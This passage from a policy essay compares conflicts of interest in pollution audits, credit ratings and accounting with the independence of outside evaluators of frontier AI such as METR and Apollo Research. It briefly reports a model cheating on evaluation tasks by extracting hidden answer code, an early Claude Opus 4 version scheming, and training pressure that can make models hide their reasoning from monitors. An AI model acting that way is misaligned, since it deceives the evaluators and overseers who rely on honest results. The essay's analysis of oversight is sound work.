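- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned up to 50% more per audit than the least accurate ones.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the other 240 plants to see how honest auditors were under the old rules. For particulates, the fine dust that leaves a boiler's chimney, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and 73% of all their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Auditors seem to have picked numbers that were legal but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant obeying the law.

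Under the new rules, such false readings were about 80% less common. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't be due to more honest firms joining the scheme. The improvement was incomplete, since auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% for the engineers.

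The factories responded by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' own research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because honest reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

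The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. Part of the reduction comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were real, because the plants had long records of violations.

The experiment also can't show which part of the package worked. Every plant under the new rules got randomly assigned auditors, pooled payment and back-checks together, and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The bonus for accuracy was added a year later, and reported pollution jumped when it began, which suggests the bonus helped. But the bonus wasn't randomly assigned, so another change at that time could have caused the jump. A higher fee alone would probably have done little, because if no one checked, an auditor could take the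 extra money without reporting more accurately.

The reform cost roughly $1,300 per plant. The researchers put the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal every problem, since the engineers who do the back-checks could eventually collude with the auditors. The regulator was convinced enough to extend random assignment to the whole state in 2015, using software so that neither its staff nor the auditors could influence who audits whom.

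### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A better rating lets a company borrow more cheaply. Investors originally paid for ratings, but charging them became difficult once they could cheaply photocopy the ratings and pass them on. In the early 1970s the agencies started charging the companies they rated.

The two largest rating agencies began charging bond issuers four years apart, which allowed researchers to compare them. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) looked at bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Until 1974 only Moody's charged issuers, and it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's (S&P) did. After S&P also began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

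S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would have affected other bonds too, so this pattern is fairly strong evidence of a conflict of interest.

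Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same switch and found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults and predicted them earlier. A company may tell an agency more when the two have a contract, so some of the higher ratings may have reflected good news that investors couldn't see. An agency may both learn more from a paying client and rate it more leniently.

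Charging investors for ratings again wouldn't remove the conflict either. An investor who already owns a bond wants its rating to stay high, because a downgrade lowers its price. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that clients' holdings biased participants' ratings, although less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that companies shop around for generous agencies, but argues that banning the practice would not be enough to make ratings accurate. Gujarat's pool avoided part of this problem because the money came from neither the factory nor its shareholders.

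### More agencies, more generous ratings

Regulators have often hoped that competition would improve credit ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) tested this in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* by comparing how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed across industries as a third agency, Fitch, grew. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

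Where Fitch's market share grew more, its rivals issued higher ratings. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. In a stricter comparison that followed the same companies over time, the figure was one in nine.

The ratings also became less informative. Agencies divide companies into a safer group, called investment grade, and a riskier one. In industries where Fitch was weak, companies that S&P put in the riskier group were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those in the safer group. Where Fitch was strong, they were 2.2 times as likely.

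In the model, a third agency raises *d* by making it easier for an unhappy client to leave. It may also lower *L*, because agencies protect their reputations for the sake of future profits, and competition reduces those profits.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries. Competition has helped in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that ratings of insurance companies improved after a second agency entered and that competition made stock analysts less biased. They point out that stock analysts make short-term predictions, so their customers soon learn who was right, while a bond may not come due for 20 years. This evidence does not show that fewer AI evaluators would be better, but it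 also gives little reason to expect new ones to make reports tougher if developers can choose among them.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001 a group of Andersen's accountants discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to Fox News (2015), they talked about the money Enron's finance chief was making from a partnership that did business with Enron. They also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, and judged that Andersen could manage the risks. In August an Enron employee, Sherron Watkins, warned Andersen about the company's hidden deals, and in December Enron went bankrupt.

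Andersen had destroyed documents about the audit, and in 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice. The firm gave up its licences, and competitors bought most of its business. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that the damage to Andersen's reputation kept the firm from returning.

The Enron case suggests that reputation is not enough to keep auditors honest. Andersen had about $9 billion in yearly revenue worldwide, so even at $100 million a year, Enron would have brought in only about 1% of it. The firm had far more to lose than to gain. But the partners who handled Enron depended on that one client for much of their standing and pay, while the losses fell on tens of thousands of colleagues who had never worked for it. An evaluation company with many clients could have the same problem if one team's jobs depend on a single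 developer.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*), which created a board to inspect and discipline the auditors of public companies. The board can bar an accountant or close a firm's audit business. For deliberate or repeated violations, it can fine a firm up to $15 million and an individual up to $750,000.

The Act also limits what auditors can sell to the companies they audit. According to FindLaw, the detailed rules forbid ten kinds of service, including bookkeeping, designing financial systems, valuing assets and running the client's internal audits. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, and a committee of the client's independent directors, not its managers, hires the auditor.

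These measures reduce *V* and raise *p* and *L*, but they leave much of *d* in place because the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, wanted companies to change their audit firm regularly, but Congress did not require it.

It is hard to tell how much the Act improved audits, because it changed many rules for thousands of companies at once and left no similar group under the old rules. There is some reason to expect the board's inspections to help because, as with Gujarat's back-checks, auditors know that someone may review their work. But Duflo and colleagues, who discuss the Act, wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

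One argument for the ban on consulting is psychological. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who suggest that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The results from Gujarat count against the strongest version of this view, because the same audit firms reported more honestly where their incentives had changed.

Some studies found that consulting fees had little effect on audits, while others found that clients who paid their auditors more for consulting were more likely to manipulate their profits. Some studies may have found little effect because the audit fee alone gives an auditor a strong motive to keep the client. If so, a ban on consulting would remove only part of the conflict of interest.

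### When reputation is enough

Many paid assessors are honest, partly out of self-interest, since nobody would pay for a rating that investors ignored. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Covitz and Harrison, which found that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002. Even in Gujarat, some evidence suggested that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Investors who relied on a false report can also sue the auditor, which adds to *L*.

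Reputation works best when customers quickly learn who was right and the assessor earns enough from its good name to want to protect it. In Gujarat, the customers who chose the auditor often wanted a lenient report, so a reputation for leniency could be worth more than one for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues think markets with a few large assessors give better incentives, but note that recent American history suggests even these markets need a regulator.

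### What carries over to AI

A developer can decide not to rehire an evaluator, so the evaluator has the same basic incentive as an auditor in Gujarat. An evaluator may also need the developer's permission to see unreleased models. Its *V* therefore includes future access, which may matter more than money to a non-profit group whose research depends on it. A pool that paid evaluators would have to assign access too, because letting developers decide who gets it would leave much of *d* in place.

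*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, borrows several rules from accounting. Payment would not depend on the audit's result, auditors would publish their conflicts of interest, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer it had audited. The proposal would also restrict the other services that auditors sell to developers. AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluators, already requires them to disclose financial dependence.

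The small size of the industry makes some of these rules hard to follow. Other professions worry when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's income. An evaluator with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay under 15% and at least ten to stay within 10%, and there are barely that many frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that the limit may have to be higher. It also notes that many experts own shares in AI companies. If six firms can test a model's knowledge of biology and four have a financial tie to its developer, only two are left to choose from at random.

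Random assignment also creates a security risk, because each new evaluator adds an access path. New evaluators also need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need such time to learn. Longer assignments would also limit the number of outsiders who get access.

Back-checks are harder to copy in AI evaluation. A second engineer in Gujarat could put the same instrument in the same chimney and expect a similar number. AI evaluators don't agree on how to measure many dangerous abilities, and two honest evaluators can get different results from the same model by chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at a dangerous task on each attempt. An evaluator who lets it try ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no successes, so a second evaluator who sees two hasn't proved that the first one lied.

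A back-check could still show whether the evaluator did the work it described. Someone independent could count the runs, read and rescore a random sample of transcripts, and repeat some tests on the same saved copy of the model with the same settings. That would catch an evaluator who skipped tests or left out bad results, but not one who chose easy tests, so the evaluator should commit to its test plan before it sees any results.

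The lack of a regulator is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat's regulator could force plants to accept an auditor and close those that polluted too much, whereas a pool for AI would currently depend on developers agreeing to join. Developers could pay a fixed yearly amount to an independent administrator, which would choose the evaluators, set fees high enough for thorough work and order the back-checks. A developer might leave after a bad report, but the agreement could require several years' notice and a public explanation. It could also set out in advance what a developer must do if an evaluator finds a dangerous ability, such as delaying the release until it has added safeguards.

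## How independent the evaluators of frontier AI are

Most outside evaluations of frontier AI begin when a developer invites an evaluator. Nobody assigns evaluators to developers the way Gujarat now assigns auditors to factories. The developer decides what the evaluator can see and usually keeps some control over what the evaluator publishes. METR has disclosed an unusual amount about these terms, which makes it the easiest evaluator to study and to criticise. Evaluators that disclose less may well be under the same pressures.

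### Who gets the invitation

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public. METR lists 15 evaluations of how well models work on their own. It did three without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models with public weights, and the other 12 in partnership with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator can test a closed model after release by buying an ordinary account, but needs the developer's help to test the model earlier, remove its safeguards or read its unedited reasoning.

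A developer can therefore punish a harsh report without making any threat, simply by not inviting the evaluator back.

Developers also set the criteria for independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic had chosen METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture is a debatable choice because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude and help clients adopt Claude. Accenture is too large to depend on this business, but the people who run the partnership could lose a lot from a damaging report, like the Andersen partners who handled the Enron account.

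An evaluator may also have to judge a policy it helped design. When Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, it thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its advice. A week later, METR explained why it found such policies promising, according to METR's *Updates*, a list of its publications. METR now reviews the risk reports Anthropic writes under later versions of the policy. Few other groups had the expertise to advise Anthropic in 2023, but METR's advisory role gives it a reason to want the policy to look successful.

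### What the evaluator can see

For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a version without safeguards, the raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

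The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating. Counting it as failure gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond what the tests can reliably measure. METR didn't trust either number. It still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI progress and other benchmark scores, that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. The conclusion was probably right, but those benchmark scores came from OpenAI, the company under assessment.

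METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one way evaluators can check what a developer tells them. METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide its abilities. It asked Anthropic to show the answers to employees, then sought private interviews with other employees who had not seen them. Employees in either group could contradict a false answer. However, METR had managed only one such interview by publication, and it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the model.

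Embedded evaluators can check much more. In August 2026, METR staff began working at Anthropic with access to internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave them equipment and workspace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team put in the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly half a year of work for one person, a lot for an outside evaluation but very little compared with the work it was assessing.

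### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, so developers cannot pressure it by threatening to withhold a fee. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Most of its money comes from donors, who committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Other evaluators accept payment, and OpenAI offers it to all of its outside assessors.

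The best-known dispute over hidden funding concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems by professional mathematicians that Epoch AI released in November 2024. The best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a contractor pointed out on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

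OpenAI had paid for the problems and could see most of them, along with the solutions. Epoch AI said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but that was a different version of the model, tested on a different selection of problems and probably with less computing power.

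Epoch AI published the main terms of the deal, including OpenAI's ownership of 300 problems. It also prepared 50 problems whose solutions it would keep from OpenAI, and promised to tell future contributors at the start about funding and access to their work. The 50 problems matter most because, unlike disclosure alone, they give suspicious readers a way to check whether a model does worse on questions whose answers its developer has never had.

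### Who can change the report

A developer has good reasons to review an evaluator's report before publication, since the report may contain training secrets or instructions for an attack. But the developer can also use that review to suppress an unwelcome finding. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat an unreleased model's output, and the evaluator's own work with that model, as OpenAI's confidential information. This restriction eases when the model becomes public, so a developer that used a dangerous model only internally could keep an outside finding about it secret for much longer. The excerpts also make the contract's terms confidential, so an evaluator might need permission even to describe these restrictions.

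OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that METR did not change the report's conclusions or tone. But METR also says OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

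METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, discloses that Anthropic had an even broader power, to veto publication altogether. Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing. It had also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. This protection is useful and easy to provide, although it wouldn't reveal what a blocked review had found.

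By the autumn, METR and Anthropic had replaced the veto with a narrower right. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could say when Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

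| Published | What METR assessed | Developer's power before publication | What the developer removed | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review under a non-disclosure agreement | Nothing | Low |
| May 2026 | Anthropic's February report on automated research | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing | Very low |
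| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval by legal and communications teams | Nothing that changed conclusions or tone | Below "Critical" for self-improvement |
| November 2026 | Speed of AI research at Anthropic, and its August risk report | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Low for the models of mid-July |

More access made the evaluation harder for outsiders to check. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can see this range but little of what led METR to it.

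Six weeks earlier, Cotra (2026) had warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on verdicts of this kind. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing personally, argues that publishing evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to choose an overly friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but not that it had interpreted difficult evidence correctly. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also serious, since details that speed up its competitors could increase the danger that METR was trying to measure.

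Even a heavily redacted review can reveal something the developer left out. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report. There, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was technically consistent with all of this, but it made the conclusion seem more certain than Anthropic considered it. Readers learned about the difference because METR had read the private version and Anthropic let METR describe it.

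### What METR's criticism is worth

METR's May review severely criticized Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research with catastrophic results. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%.

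Five of the 16 employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of it. METR added that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result towards low risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

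METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a key field of research. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

The November disagreement had larger consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such thresholds exist to prompt action before the risk becomes high, so a company that misses one can react late even if it correctly judges the current risk to be low.

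These reviews are good evidence that METR can criticise a developer that controls its access. Suppose an evaluator free of pressure would seriously criticise a weak risk report 90% of the time, and one under pressure would do so 60% of the time. A reader who starts out thinking the evaluator is equally likely to be either, and then sees three critical reviews of weak reports, should raise the chance that it is free of pressure from 50% to about 77%. These percentages are invented, but under most reasonable assumptions the reader would still have some doubt that the evaluator is free of pressure.

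Part of the doubt arises because, in all four rows of the table, METR accepted that the current risk was low or below the developer's highest threshold. The models may have been fairly safe, and an honest evaluator would then have reached the same conclusion. Readers can't tell from the published reports whether METR considered a harsher verdict and dropped it. Its disclosures don't settle this either, because a developer's right to block a finding doesn't prove that it changed one.

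The May review came out about three months after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so it caused Anthropic some embarrassment but no loss of revenue. A company that tolerates criticism of a model already on sale might react differently to a report that would delay its next one.

### Whether outside findings change releases

The developer makes the final decision about a release, and outside reviews often come too late to affect it. METR began its official review of the first sabotage report in August 2025, three months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. A later METR review, published in May 2026, began about a month after the release of Opus 4.6.

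Evaluators have had more effect when they came in earlier. Before the release of Opus 4, Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception by AI models, tested an early version and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version. Anthropic published the finding and the advice on the day it released a later version, which it said had much less of the problem. But Anthropic itself decided that the later version was good enough.

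Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, outside reviewers recommended changes to an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI changed the experiment, recorded which recommendations it adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This record is more useful than a general statement that experts took part, because readers can judge the reasons.

An evaluator's questions can also be more useful than its final judgment. In 2025 Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make monitoring less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Over successive drafts, the number of significant issues in METR's review fell from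 six to three.

According to the footnote that gives the numbers, that fall came after Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. Readers can't check this without the drafts, so they can't rule out that the evaluator softened under pressure. In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews, one of the risk report as it first received it and one of the corrected version. It did this in March for the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and again in May. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which criticisms disappeared and why.

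The effect of the November reviews is harder to trace. On 10 November, five days after METR published them, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. METR's criticism may have hastened the announcement, but METR had shared its work with Anthropic before publication, and the company could have reached the same view from its own data.

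### A standard and an open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has a standard for this work, AEF-1, which lists minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency and includes a checklist for evaluators. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes its main clauses on independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. The developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including a competitor's shareholding. The checklist also has a question about whether anyone on the evaluation works at the same time for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

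AEF-1 mostly tells evaluators what to disclose, whereas the Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026 tells developers what to provide. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, and they set five conditions for embedded evaluators:

- Developers should use independent evaluators that keep full editorial control. A frontier developer should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings.
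- Several organisations with different expertise should take part, and they should be free to report where they disagree with each other or with the developer's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to talk directly to the developer's board and publish their findings and evidence. Developers may redact only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and have a limited time to do so.
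- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would continue after such a conclusion.
- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to the private data of customers and other outsiders.

The condition on funding addresses the same problem as Gujarat's central pool, but the letter doesn't specify who would provide the money. The redaction rule wouldn't have prevented what happened in November either, because training methods that could help a competitor are intellectual property. A developer could follow the letter's rules and still remove most of the important evidence. A rule that let a second evaluator read the unredacted version and say whether it supported the conclusions would help, but it would also give one more organisation access to secrets.

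Some signatories have an interest in the outcome, including leaders and staff of Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which would have more work and influence if developers adopted the letter's proposals. But Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan also signed, and they don't run evaluation companies. The signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers. The Center for Democracy and Technology warned that month in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

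### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for a pilot. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover a secure workplace at the company, talks with employees, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication.

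According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. They will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, in training and when OpenAI uses the models internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller, six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.

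Apollo Research also obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. This improves on the 2025 contract excerpts, which made the terms confidential. However, Apollo and OpenAI have done joint research on training meant to prevent scheming, so Apollo may now have to judge methods it helped to study. It knows those methods better than a newcomer would, but it may find it harder to conclude that the earlier work missed something.

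Critics mostly object to the limits on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but calls the four organisations good choices and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent evaluators. That may be true, since the accord commits companies to less than Altman offered.

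Narrow access is also safer, since each evaluator adds another way into a developer's systems. OpenAI can reasonably limit access to the weights while letting evaluators choose which test results, incident records and employees they examine. Limiting that choice would be more worrying, because a developer could use the limits to steer evaluators away from a problem.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

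*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the whole field is too close to the industry. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One Forum signatory who runs an evaluation group used to advise OpenAI on policy. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators relied on grants from a charity tied to oil money.

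The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, but it is weaker evidence about what evaluators write. Someone who left a developer because of its safety record may judge it more harshly than a stranger would, and also knows where to look for problems. Bak-Coleman expects such replies, including that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, and answers that the objection is to the structure, not to individuals. METR's own conflict-of-interest policy uses a similar test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

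People involved in the Forum's project responded to this first post by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. The second post, on 3 December, describes the gaps Bak-Coleman found in it, and the Forum does not appear to have answered publicly yet. The most convincing gap is that the checklist covers only simultaneous employment, so someone who left the developer last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman found that one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic had been in talks with the company about a job.

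METR had published this itself in the disclosures that accompany the assessment, so the case shows that the checklist question is too narrow, not that METR hid anything. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers job talks already, but a general duty is easier to overlook than a direct question. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR researcher who worked on a report covering OpenAI soon after leaving the company, a move the report's checklist did not mention. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

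A second gap is that AEF-1's ban on control mentions only the developer under evaluation, so it wouldn't stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would let it keep assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

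This conflict could make a report on OpenAI too harsh, while Goodfire's hope of being invited back could make it too soft, and the two pressures don't reliably cancel out. OpenAI's secrets are also at risk, a concern much like the one that drove customers away from Scale AI after Meta bought a stake in it. Anthropic invested far less in Goodfire than Meta did in Scale, and a minority investor normally has no right to see a client's files, but OpenAI could still ask Goodfire to keep the assessment away from anyone who reports to investors.

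Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does too little about relatives and friends, donors with shares in AI companies, and the hope of future access. The control clause covers only the developer, so it doesn't apply to donors. The general duty to disclose relevant conflicts could cover shares held by a donor or an evaluator's relative, but the evaluator decides whether they are relevant. Every evaluator that wants to test another closed model depends on future access, so disclosing this tells readers little. Only guaranteed access for several years would reduce the pressure on evaluators.

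The Forum could easily narrow the other gaps by extending the checklist to jobs and consulting in the past four years, naming competitors in the clause on control, and asking evaluators to list their largest donors' known stakes in AI companies. Banning everyone with such ties would be a mistake, because there are few experts and many have worked for a developer. The case for excluding evaluators who are in job talks is much clearer. An evaluator who wants to discuss a job with the company under assessment can leave the team first, and a colleague can recheck the work already done.

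## What developers disclose about their suppliers, and what the law requires

METR told the public about its evaluator's job talks even though no law required it to. Developers publish much less about the outside firms they hire, and what they do publish often depends on which law applies. Under European privacy law, a company that handles personal data for business customers has to tell them which subcontractors it uses, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish lists of these "subprocessors". No law requires a similar list of the firms whose workers rate unreleased models, so customers can't look up which firms those are.

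### What the four companies publish

In its system card for Claude 4, which describes how the model was trained and tested, Anthropic lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources of training data but doesn't name any of them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators worth one point each. The average score was 40, down from 58 in the previous edition. Some of the fall may be because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time.

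Three indicators concern the people who make training data, and in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* Anthropic scored zero on all of them:

- **The five largest sources of new human-made data.** Anthropic answered that it uses its own teams and a variety of outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary.
- **The instructions it gives those sources.** Anthropic had published instructions with older research, but the scorers couldn't tell whether it still used them.
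- **Workers' pay, location and protections.** Anthropic has published well-being standards for vendors that supply crowd workers, but not what the workers earn.

The last zero makes Anthropic look more secretive than it is. A company could also have earned that point by admitting that it didn't know how its suppliers treat workers, so the index measures candour rather than how well workers are treated.

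Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that Google, OpenAI and Meta submitted their own reports, while the Stanford team prepared Anthropic's. The four companies have since replaced the models it covers. None of them appears to publish a list of its data suppliers. Public lists of the suppliers' customers come from journalists, leaks and the suppliers' own investor pitches.

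Developers are more open about evaluators, probably because an outside test makes a model look more trustworthy. OpenAI names many of its testers and has published excerpts from their contracts. Anthropic names the evaluators it considers independent, and has let METR say when Anthropic removed something important. In November 2025, Google named Apollo Research and two other firms among the testers of Gemini 3, but it does not appear to have published the terms on which they worked, and Meta does not appear to have published terms for its evaluators either.

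Evaluators disclose more about their conflicts of interest than developers do. No developer appears to publish whether its researchers own shares in the data start-ups they buy from.

### When the public finds out

The table gives four dates for eight incidents that involved a vendor or an evaluator.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, OpenAI's customer records | November 2025 | About 9 November | 26 November | 26 November |
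| Mercor | On or after 24 March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 1 April |
| Mythos Preview | From 7 April 2026 | April, after a tip | Unknown | 21 April by Bloomberg, 14 August by Anthropic |
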